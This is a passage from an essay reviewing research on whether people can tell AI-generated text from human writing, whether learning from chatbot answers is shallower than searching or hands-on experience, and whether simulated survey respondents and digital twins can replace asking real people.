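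Kitchen reviews are a hard test, though, because real ones average about 30 words, which gives readers little to judge by. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that covered a wider range of material. Of 24 results on text, only two were clearly better than chance. In one, 576 readers of Hungarian stories were right 66% of the time. The other came from a study of only 21 women. Those warned that they might be chatting with a program were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned.

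Ramos's count probably slightly understates how well people can identify generated text. It uses the number of judges as the sample size, however many texts each of them read, so a study with few judges could hardly show that they did better than chance. Two people who rated applicants to a physical therapy course spotted generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but under this method their results can't count as clearly better than chance. Most people do seem to be guessing, but a few may be able to tell the difference.

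Generated news is no easier to detect than generated reviews. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements and rated human and generated news texts almost identically. Text from small models that anyone can download fooled them as well as text from GPT-4o did. People improved over their first 15 to 20 texts, but after about 30 they got worse and increasingly answered "fake". Readers who are tired of being fooled may start rejecting real first-hand accounts.

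### Why "I" and "my daughter" mislead

Jakesch and colleagues found that participants agreed with one another more often than chance would predict but were right no more often than chance, so they must have been using some of the same bad clues. When asked to explain a judgement, 40% mentioned what the profile was about, and many took details of family or life experience as signs of a human author.

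The researchers then compared the features that made people suspect a program with the features that generated profiles really had.

| Feature of the profile | What readers took it for | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| First person | A human author | Nothing either way |
| Family | A human author | Nothing either way |
| Past events | A human author | Nothing either way |
| Grammatical mistakes | A program | More often a human author |
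| Long words and rare word pairs | A program | More often a human author |
| Nonsense or repetition | A program | A program |

A rule that used only the last row would have been right 58.8% of the time, more often than readers were. The researchers also used people's guesses to generate profiles designed to seem especially human. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

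Readers can reasonably treat a first-person account as evidence that the writer had the experience. When a person writes "I slipped on the third stone", either she slipped or she is lying, and most people have no reason to lie about that. A model can write the same sentence because accounts of river crossings often contain one like it. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) describes a study by Wen and Laporte in which raters couldn't reliably distinguish people's accounts of their experiences from accounts written by ChatGPT.

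Once a clue is known, somebody can ask a model to imitate it. In a pilot study, Kovács noticed that people looked for typos and words in capitals, so he told GPT-4 to include them. Meng and colleagues analysed thousands of real reviews before writing their instructions. They asked for about five mistakes in every ten reviews, with more in the two- and three-star ones, and for touches of "episodic memory or nostalgia" to suggest that the writer had used the product. The table above therefore records what worked against the models of 2022, and a careful forger could reverse several of the patterns it lists today.

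Fake complaints are especially hard to spot. Meng and colleagues' participants were too suspicious of positive reviews and too trusting of negative fakes, and Fröhnel and colleagues also found that people were worse at spotting negative fakes. People presumably learn this habit from advertising, since most fake reviews have been written to sell something. A walker with the same habit would doubt a report describing the ridge as magical and believe a complaint about a missing signpost and a bog, although a model can produce either.

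### Readers who do better

Some people are very good at telling generated articles from human ones. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to judge 300 articles, half of them from American newspapers and magazines and half generated from the same headlines. Four readers who seldom used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 57% of the generated articles but also mislabeled about half of the human ones. Five who often wrote or edited with such models caught 93% of the generated articles in the first batch and mislabeled 4% or fewer of the human ones. The majority vote of those five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

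The experts looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The others were suspicious of any fancy word. They also thought people wrote more grammatically than programs, although people made more mistakes.

Five readers is a very small sample, and Russell and colleagues found four of them by looking for people like the first, who had done well. When the researchers switched to a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro, one of the five caught only five of its 30 articles, and none after the researchers told the model to write more like a human. That reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer. The others adapted, but all these models are now old, and the words that gave away last year's models may no longer identify generated text.

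Meng and colleagues found no link between familiarity with language models and accuracy. Both results may be right, because a saucepan review is too short for the formulaic ending that an article of several hundred words can have, and editing a model's prose every day is a different kind of familiarity from having tried a chatbot.

Practice can help readers recognise generated text if they are told whether each guess was right. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Half of the participants learned after each pair whether they had chosen correctly, and they became more accurate and better at judging when they were likely to be right. Those who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Feedback had not helped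 in an earlier study by Jakesch and colleagues, but they showed profiles one at a time, and it is easier to compare two texts side by side.

Ordinary readers are like the group without feedback. If the walker believes a trip report that says the bridge is out, then finds it standing, she learns that the report was wrong but not whether its writer was a forgetful hiker or a program, so she gets no better at telling them apart.

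### Why easy reading feels true

Readers may believe a text because it reads well, even if they have no opinion about who wrote it. People tend to judge a statement truer when it is easy to take in, a quality psychologists call *processing fluency*. In the related *illusory truth effect*, people are more likely to believe a statement they have come across before, whether or not it is accurate.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues explain that this habit usually serves people well because, in everyday talk, fluency tends to go with familiarity, honesty and competence. Someone who has crossed a ford twenty times can describe it without hesitating, while someone making it up may stumble. But when experimenters make a statement easier to read, people rate it as more accurate, even though it is no truer.

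People also judge credibility by how confident someone sounds. In a mock trial that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe, jurors found the more confident witnesses more credible and more expert. In a later experiment, people trusted a very confident eyewitness to an accident more than a cautious one, and began to discount the confidence only after they learned from experience that it was misplaced.

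These experiments used human witnesses or short statements, so they don't measure how far a chatbot's prose raises belief. But the explanation for their results suggests that fluent generated text should raise belief, even though its fluency is not a useful sign of knowledge. A model writes as smoothly about a ford nobody has described as about one that thousands have. If it also supplies three websites with the same false claim, the second and third articles add no evidence, but they can make the claim more familiar to the reader.

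### What "epistemia" claims, and what anyone has measured

*Epistemia* means plausible wording that takes the place of evaluation. The term covers two rather different pieces of work, and readers can easily mistake the first for proof of the second.

The first is an experiment in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which asked six language models to rate 2,286 news websites as reliable or unreliable. It compared their ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites against set standards. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They agreed less often on the sites it rated reliable, and two of the models rated about a third of those unreliable.

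Some models did almost as well without reading the sites. Google's Gemini scored 0.86 out of a perfect 1 when it could read a homepage and 0.78 when it had only the web address. Loru and colleagues suspect that the models rely more on associations from their training than on a page's content. That is plausible, although a person asked about a famous newspaper would also answer without opening it.

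The researchers then had 50 volunteers in Rome and a team of Gemini programs follow the same steps. Each picked five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and judged the site's reliability. Both ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini gave the next most weight to openness about who owns and funds the site, which professional fact-checkers also value. The volunteers seldom chose ownership and gave more weight to professional writing and the absence of manipulative language. On the 27 Italian sites that both groups rated, the volunteers' verdicts bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's. Gemini identified every unreliable site but also rejected most of the reliable ones.

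Loru and colleagues measured how models and people judge news sites. None of the volunteers read a generated answer, so the study could not show whether reading one makes people check less. The results even count slightly against the idea that machines substitute plausible style for checking, since the people, rather than the models, judged by style.

In the second piece of work, an argument published two months later, Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that a search engine used to return a list of documents, and the reader had to decide which to trust. A chatbot returns one finished answer, and the disagreements among its sources disappear. They trace the problem to seven differences between people and models, including that people have lived through events, care about outcomes and can notice that they don't know something. They conclude that epistemia persists even when the answers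 are accurate, because the reader still hasn't evaluated anything.

This last claim is too strong as it stands, because it would also count against the walker who takes the warden's word over the phone. What matters is whether somebody did the evaluating. The part about readers' behaviour can be tested, for instance by giving one group a finished answer and another a list of documents, and counting how many in each group check a false claim. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that readers will check less, but they don't report such a test. (Whether people also learn less from finished answers is a separate question.)

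Cabitza and Colombo share the worry, but they object to comparing a lone model with a person who has colleagues and institutions. They give the example of two clinicians. One asks a general chatbot a question and reads the reply. The other uses the same model inside a system that finds the relevant passages of an official guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict, and requires the clinician to sign each claim before it enters the patient's record. The model lacks the same seven things in both cases, but a patient would have good reason to prefer the second clinician.

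They also think people are less reliable than the argument implies, because people often misjudge their own certainty and invent reasons afterwards. Human knowledge is reliable largely because people catch such mistakes through records, replication and hostile review. Loru and colleagues' volunteers are good evidence for this. They had bodies, memories and motives, but they couldn't tell a reliable news site from an unreliable one without a professional fact-checker's procedures.

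The example of the clinicians is imaginary, though, and it works only if the second one reads the guideline before signing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues fear that search tools and citations will make readers trust an answer more without making them check it. Cabitza and Colombo share some of this fear and warn against "decorative citations", which look open to inspection but don't let anyone see how a source supports a claim. They use the term *eikotic closure*, from the Greek for "likely", for a system's presentation of a plausible answer as though the inquiry were over. Which side is right about a given product depends on how many of its users open the links, which a company could count.

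### Looking for the person instead of the style

In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight categories. Only 4.4% of the reviews expressed suspicion that a program had written the book. The share was highest for books about generative AI, at 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews), followed by gardening books, at 5.7%.

Some reviewers used "AI-generated" only as an insult for dull or formulaic writing. Others gave concrete evidence, such as an author they had looked up and couldn't find, generated pictures, or leftover pieces of a chatbot conversation. Dibia classified nine reviews of books outside AI and computing whose writers suspected AI, and four of these reviews relied mainly on this kind of evidence.

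Dibia didn't establish which of the books a program had written. Still, a missing author is much better evidence of missing experience than a dull paragraph is, particularly in gardening, where readers pay for what somebody learned by growing things. Half of the critical reviews of the book with the highest share of suspicious reviews mentioned AI, but few buyers will see those warnings because the book averaged 4.1 stars.

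Some generated text is based on real experience, but not that of any one person. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes stories that a model composed from comments by members of a community. When researchers asked readers whether AI had written what they read, 28% said yes for the raw comments and 48% for the stories that mixed experiences with opinions. After learning the truth, one reader said that the stories felt less genuine than hearing from real parents but captured views that many parents probably held. That reaction seems sensible, because such a story can fairly report what a group of parents went through, but readers can't ask the mother in it further questions because she doesn't exist.

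A 2023 British government study, which Meng and colleagues cite, defined a fake product review as one that doesn't reflect a genuine experience of the product and aims to mislead, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Under this definition, a customer who gets a chatbot to tidy her review of a saucepan she owns hasn't written a fake. The study estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake, and in 2024 the government announced a ban on fake reviews.

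The definition uses the right criterion, but nobody can enforce it by reading the reviews. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites are open to automated fraud unless they can verify that reviewers bought the product. Proof of purchase is still only partial evidence of experience, since someone can buy a saucepan and never cook with it, and a seller can refund a friend. Ramos similarly argues that personal statements should count only for the checkable facts they contain about what an applicant has done.

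Walkers get no record of crossing a footbridge, but readers can sometimes check other details in their accounts. If someone writes in a trip report that they stayed at the hut on Saturday and found the bridge gone on Sunday morning, another walker can check the stay by ringing the warden and asking who signed the hut book.

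## Do people learn less from generated answers than from finding out for themselves?

A walker who reads a genuine, accurate trip report may still learn less than she would have at the stream, or she may learn more. Psychologists were comparing learning from descriptions with learning from experience long before language models, mostly in gambling experiments.

### Seven easy crossings

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two options, such as losing 3 points for certain or taking a 10% risk of losing 32. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw two buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random. They could press as often as they liked before choosing for real money.

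Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the risk, compared with 72% of those who used the buttons. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

One reason is that people stop looking too soon. The students typically pressed about 15 times in total, or roughly seven times per button, and someone who tries a thing seven times can easily miss what happens one time in ten. Say the stream below the hut runs dangerously high on one day in ten, and a walker has forded it on seven separate days. If each day's level is independent of the others, the chance that she has never met high water is

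0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

If a ford is dangerous about one day in ten, almost half of the people who cross it on seven independent days will never see it dangerous, and could honestly describe it as safe. The chance of seeing no danger is even higher if all seven crossings fall in one dry week, because wet days tend to come together. A person would need 29 independent crossings to bring that chance below 5%. They could learn the same thing in a few seconds from a sign reading "dangerous about one day in ten", provided somebody had kept count.

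Hertwig and colleagues suspect that something similar makes doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. They cite a rate of about one seizure per 14,000 children for a common childhood vaccine. A doctor who has given it to 1,000 children has about a 93% chance of never having seen a seizure follow, while a parent who reads the one-in-14,000 figure may give the risk too much weight.

Reading the odds doesn't guarantee a good choice. One of the problems offered either 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4, which is worth slightly more on average. Among the students who used the buttons, 88% chose the gamble, compared with only 36% of those who read the odds. Across all six problems, readers chose the option with the better expected payoff 51% of the time, about what random guessing would achieve, and button-pressers chose it 41% of the time.

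The *description-experience gap* is the difference between the choices people make after reading about their options and the choices they make after trying them. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points on the usual measure. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and nearly disappeared when both were risky. In 36% of trials, people stopped trying the options before they had seen every possible outcome. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained even when sampling error was close to zero.

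A walker deciding between the ford and a long detour over the road bridge faces roughly the sort of choice that produces the larger gap, so an accurate figure for the ford's risk could help her a good deal. But the descriptions in these experiments were complete and correct because the experimenters had set the odds themselves, whereas a language model can write that a ford is "usually safe" when nobody has counted how many crossings go wrong.

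### Watching someone else do it

A walker can learn from a figure that the ford is dangerous, but she can't learn the skill of crossing it that way. People who want to learn a skill often begin by watching somebody who has it. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports a survey of 500 people in which 72% thought watching was the most effective way to start, ahead of reading or listening to instructions.

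Kardas and O'Brien then showed people a short video of a skilled performance, either once or 20 times in a row, and compared how well viewers expected to do with how well viewers did. In the dart experiment, some participants made predictions and others threw, while in the other two experiments each participant did both.

| Task | Predicted after one viewing | Actual after one viewing | Predicted after 20 viewings | Actual after 20 viewings |
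|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing one dart (points out of 100) | 34 | 27 | 44 | 21 |
| Moonwalking (rated from 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze with reversed controls (% match) | 56 | 48 | 68 | 49 |

In Kardas and O'Brien's experiments, watching a skill performed more times consistently raised people's expectations of how well they would do it, but made no reliable difference to their performance. Kardas and O'Brien think viewers learn what the steps are but don't take into account that they have never felt what it is like to do them. In the last experiment, people who had watched juggling became less confident once they held the pins.

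The evidence that this applies to chatbots is weak. In another experiment, 1,003 people rated how likely they were to pull a tablecloth from under some dishes on the first try. Watching the trick 20 times raised their confidence from 3.1 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Reading instructions for a minute, instead of five seconds, raised it only from 3.0 to 3.1, which could easily be chance. Text may not produce this illusion, or a minute's reading may be too little to produce it. All these tests also covered only a first attempt, so they don't show whether watching helps people who then practise.

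### Instead of what?

Arguments about whether language models harm learning often merge three comparisons. A person may use a model instead of a search engine, which is a choice between two kinds of text. A pupil may ask it to solve an equation instead of working it out herself. A walker may ask it about a ford instead of wading in. Even if people learned less from a chatbot than from a search engine, that would not show what the walker misses by not wading in, because she would be reading text in either case.

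The largest set of experiments compares models with search engines. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants in all. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of them. In one, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They learned about gardening from either Google or ChatGPT and then wrote the friend some advice. The ChatGPT users spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into their advice.

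To rule out the possibility that ChatGPT had given its users worse information, Melumad and Yun gave another 1,979 people the same content, either as a set of linked websites or as a single summary. The pattern was the same, and it also held when people used Google's AI summaries and when the summaries included live web links.

People who had read websites also wrote longer advice that varied more from person to person. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing where it came from. They found the advice based on model answers less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

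In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad says the summaries produce "shallower knowledge". That is a reasonable reading, but the measures Hedrih describes, participants' own reports and the quality of their advice, don't test what participants knew. Short, unoriginal advice can still be right about when to plant beans. Hedrih also points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. Someone with a real garden might keep looking after reading a summary, although Melumad and Yun found the same pattern with topics that mattered to the participants.

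This is probably because searching makes people do some of the work, such as choosing keywords and comparing sources. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* suggests that students get a first answer from a model and then check it with a search engine. That would suit the walker, since a quick answer about the footbridge could tell her which notice to look for.

### Practising with the answers to hand

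A trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) shows more clearly what happens when a model does students' work for them. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in the autumn of 2023. Over four 90-minute sessions, one group practised mathematics with only their textbook and notes. A second group also had a program much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a tutoring version that gave hints but withheld the answers.

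KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group, and those with the tutor solved 127% more. On a later test of the same material, the tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group, and the ordinary ChatGPT group scored 17% lower.

The safeguards evidently prevented the harm, but students who solved more than twice as many problems learned no more than those who worked from the textbook. The trial covered one school and about 15% of one semester's mathematics. It used a model from 2023, so a better tutor might well do more.

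Students may not notice when they are learning less, just as the dart players misjudged how well they were doing. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes another trial, in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged with their work but scored lower on a test than those who studied in the traditional way.

### Programmers who let their programs crash

Adults learning on the job face a similar choice. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without help.

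The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. They weren't reliably faster either, because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. But they all finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without the assistant ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to find out why the scores differed. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to work out what was wrong. The scores differed most on questions about debugging.

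How people used the assistant also seemed to matter a great deal.

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
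| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers who had no assistant, though the 86% comes from just two people. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the curious ones might have scored well anyway, so these scores don't show that anyone can avoid the loss by asking for explanations.

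In an early pilot, Shen and Tamkin told some participants to work without AI, but 35% of them used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. To stop this, the researchers changed recruitment platforms and recorded participants' screens. An online trial without such checks may partly be comparing AI users with other AI users, which would tend to hide any effect on learning.

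GPT-4o is now several generations old, and many programmers give whole tasks to an agent that writes and tests the code. Shen and Tamkin expected such tools to reduce learning further, because the user no longer has to think about what to ask. That seems likely for someone who only wants the task finished.

### Why other studies find gains

But plenty of research suggests that language models help people learn. *The calculator analogy* summarises four large meta-analyses from 2025, all of which linked the use of language models to moderate or large gains in achievement and knowledge. In 2026, *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 trials of learning aids based on language models, with 955 students. It found an average gain in theoretical knowledge of 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student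 with such an aid would do better than about 70% of students without one.

That is a large gain, but the review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low, and the trials' results varied widely. The review estimates that a new trial's result could fall anywhere from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88. That range includes the loss of 0.74, in the same units, among Shen and Tamkin's programmers.

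The measured effect depends largely on whether students can still use the model when they are tested. In the Turkish trial, the same students did 48% better with ChatGPT and 17% worse without it, so results from the practice sessions alone would have shown a gain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a repeated finding that AI help can raise immediate performance while leaving people's later, unaided ability unchanged or lower. The outcome varies with the design of the interaction.

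Results also depend on what the comparison group does. A medical student who gets a chatbot on top of her usual lectures may learn more for the same reason she would from an extra hour with a textbook. If the chatbot replaces an hour she would have spent working through cases herself, she may learn less. A pooled average doesn't distinguish between these situations.

Small trials can measure whether people form new skills, but they don't cover how millions of people use these tools. AI companies' usage records do, but they mostly show people using skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* calls this the *stock-formation gap*, and acknowledges that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

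### Answers compared with the thing itself

These experiments with language models provide very little evidence on whether people learn less from a generated answer than from contact with what it describes, because none of them tests this directly. Melumad and Yun's participants wrote about vegetable gardens but did not have to plant one. The experiment with Turkish students compared two ways of practising mathematics, which the students could do entirely on paper.

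Shen and Tamkin's study comes closest to comparing generated answers with first-hand experience, because seeing a program crash is first-hand experience, and the programmers without an assistant saw more crashes. But those with the assistant also worked with real code, so the study compares more first-hand experience with less, rather than with none.

*Mango Mango, How to Let The Lettuce Dry Without A Spinner?* describes people who cooked with the help of an assistant based on a language model. They were mostly happy with it, and novices found its answers to basic questions particularly useful. But these are the cooks' impressions, which don't show how much they learned about cooking. The cooks were also preparing food while they asked questions, so the assistant added to their first-hand experience rather than replacing it.

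A researcher could test this by giving some novice gardeners an afternoon with a chatbot, some an afternoon with seedlings and a patch of soil, and some half an afternoon of each. A month later, they would all take a quiz and do a planting task without the chatbot. The older experiments suggest that the result would depend on what people were trying to learn. The chatbot group might well do better on rare dangers, which a gardener can go years without meeting. If a late frost kills seedlings one spring in ten, a gardener with seven springs of experience has a 48% chance of never having seen it happen. But the people who had handled the soil would probably be better at telling when it was too wet to plant.

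## Can simulated answers replace asking people?

Survey research offers a more direct test of whether generated text can replace first-hand reports. Surveys ask people about their own lives and opinions. Some researchers and companies now give the same questions to language models, instruct them to answer as particular people would, and use the results in place of people's answers. Anyone can check how close these results are by asking the people too and comparing the answers.

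Cost is a large part of the appeal of simulated answers. Tewari notes in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* that fewer people respond to pollsters than before, and that one company charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Researchers can also put tedious questions or distressing scenarios to a model without boring or upsetting anyone.

### How a model answers as somebody else

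Suppose a national park wants to know how safe its visitors feel on an exposed ridge. To simulate a survey, its staff would go through four steps:

1. They choose whom to simulate, usually by copying the mix of ages, incomes, education and so on from real records.
2. They write a short description of each person, such as a 52-year-old woman from Ohio who votes Republican and hikes twice a year.
3. They give the model one description, the question and the permitted answers, and tell it to answer as that person would.
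4. They record the answer, repeat this for every description, and count up the answers as if visitors had given them.

Researchers call this *silicon sampling*. As *synthetic respondents* explains, it aims to reproduce the opinions of a group, such as Republicans aged 30 to 45. A *digital twin* aims to reproduce one real person, so the model's instructions also include things that person has said, such as answers to earlier surveys.

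Simulated answers can match the average of people's real answers without matching how those answers vary. If half the visitors rate the ridge 1 out of 5 for safety and half rate it 5, a model that always answers 3 gets the average exactly right. But its answers show none of the disagreement, and the park can't use them to find out which visitors are frightened.

### Early hopes and an early objection

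*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces enthusiasm for simulated answers to a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 demographic descriptions of Americans and found that its answers reproduced broad patterns in political surveys. Bisbee (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, tried something similar with ChatGPT 3.5 and reported that the answers varied too little and shifted with the wording of the prompt. People's answers also shift with wording, but a pollster can learn something about people from those shifts.

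Both used models that are now very old. Digital twins were supposed to fix the lack of variety, because each twin would have a different person's history to work from.

### A thousand twins or ten people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this on 1,784 Americans who had already spent almost two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their personalities, abilities and preferences. The researchers gave each person's answers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to make a digital twin of that person. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and the twins, measuring 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

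They measured accuracy by how far each twin's answer was from its human's:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers) / (range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A second measure is the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which reflects how well the twins' answers predict who will answer higher than whom.

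| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers reach. Giving the twins 500 answers made them no more accurate than giving them 14 demographic facts, though it improved the correlation somewhat. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy does not. If two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7, a model that knows only their demographics might answer 3 for both. A model that knows more might answer 3 and 5, which gets the order right but is still one point off each time.

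The averages were off by 0.352 standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how much people's answers differ. The average answer of n randomly chosen people typically misses the true average by 1/√n standard deviations, and for ten people

1/√10 ≈ 0.32

So the park could do about as well by asking ten hikers in the car park. Adding more twins wouldn't help much, because they all come from the same model and share its errors, just as three articles copied from one walker's report repeat her mistakes.

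The twins reproduced the spread of people's answers even less well, with their answers varying less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation was 0.232.

On questions with correct answers, the twins also tended to show perfect knowledge, which the people they were modeled on didn't have. Their answers expressed more trust in other people and more acceptance of companies that use algorithms to hire. In a classic experiment on the default effect, the tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected, the twins showed a strong effect, but in a newly designed experiment they showed none. The model had probably learned the classic result from published work. A successful simulation of a famous experiment is therefore poor evidence that the model can predict people's behavior.

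### What a two-hour interview adds

The most encouraging results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI voice interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, starting with their life stories. The researchers put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a model's instructions and had it predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

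The researchers' original figure of 85%, which became famous, is the simulations' accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The researchers made this adjustment because people don't always give the same answer twice. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, the figure doesn't mean that the simulations matched 85% of answers, though it is easy to read it that way. The researchers have since revised the paper using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and report the raw figures.

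| How the answer was predicted | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the sample's commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model with a paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

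Dividing by 79.5 makes even a crude method look good. Always choosing the most common answer, without using a model, would score 75% (59.3 / 79.5).

A current model given someone's age, race, politics and so on did only about one percentage point better than that crude method. Adding the interview improved the result by another nine points. So nearly everything the model got right about individuals, beyond what is true of most people, came from what those individuals had said about themselves. A machine conducted the interviews, but the testimony was first-hand and took each person two hours to give. That may be worthwhile for a researcher with hundreds of further questions, but the park has only one question, about a ridge, and should ask people directly.

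Using interviews and surveys together also closed about half the gap in averages between real people and simulations based on demographics, and 57% of the gap in spread. It didn't improve predictions of behaviour in economic games played for real money. The average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 when the same people played again. People's accounts of their lives seem to have helped the model a lot in predicting their opinions but very little in predicting their choices with money.

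Park and colleagues found a much larger benefit from personal information than Peng and colleagues did. Park's team used a newer model and scored exact matches rather than distances. Their survey also asked about politics, religion and family, which people naturally discuss when telling their life stories. Although the team removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview, predicting these answers is still easier than predicting reactions to something the person has never mentioned.

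### Simulated polls in 2026

Pollsters are usually more interested in groups than in individuals, but models have trouble with groups too. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly and made the most errors for groups that included Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that they exaggerated the differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal. Both faults can easily arise if a model gives every simulated Republican the typical Republican answer, because Republicans will then seem to agree with one another too much and with Democrats too little.

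In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that simulated answers came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, so a model has plenty of earlier results to draw on. The park's question about the ridge is more like the newer or less prominent questions. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated polls missed the margin in 14 races by 8.3 points on the study's measure, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls. The difference is fairly small because the real polls weren't very good either. Verasight published both reports and sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the outcome.

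The most favourable recent result is *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026). Its system predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. The researchers also measured how far its predicted answers were from real ones by *total variation distance*, the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match:

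distance = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of people who gave answer i, and qᵢ is the predicted share. On questions the researchers had held back, the distance was about 4.5%, compared with 5.6% when they used the national figure as the prediction for every group.

In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) had three leading models answer questions from ten American and Canadian surveys as members of various groups. Their answers were less accurate than using the survey's average for every group.

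The two results are less contradictory than they look. Ratto gave ordinary models a description of a person, while the European system had been trained on other questions from the same families of surveys. That system could do better than the national figure partly because thousands of Europeans had already answered similar questions.

### Groups as outsiders see them

Ratto's models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Their answers also did not show differences that the surveys had found between groups on some questions about daily life, such as whether people could access services, where a group's own experience matters most.

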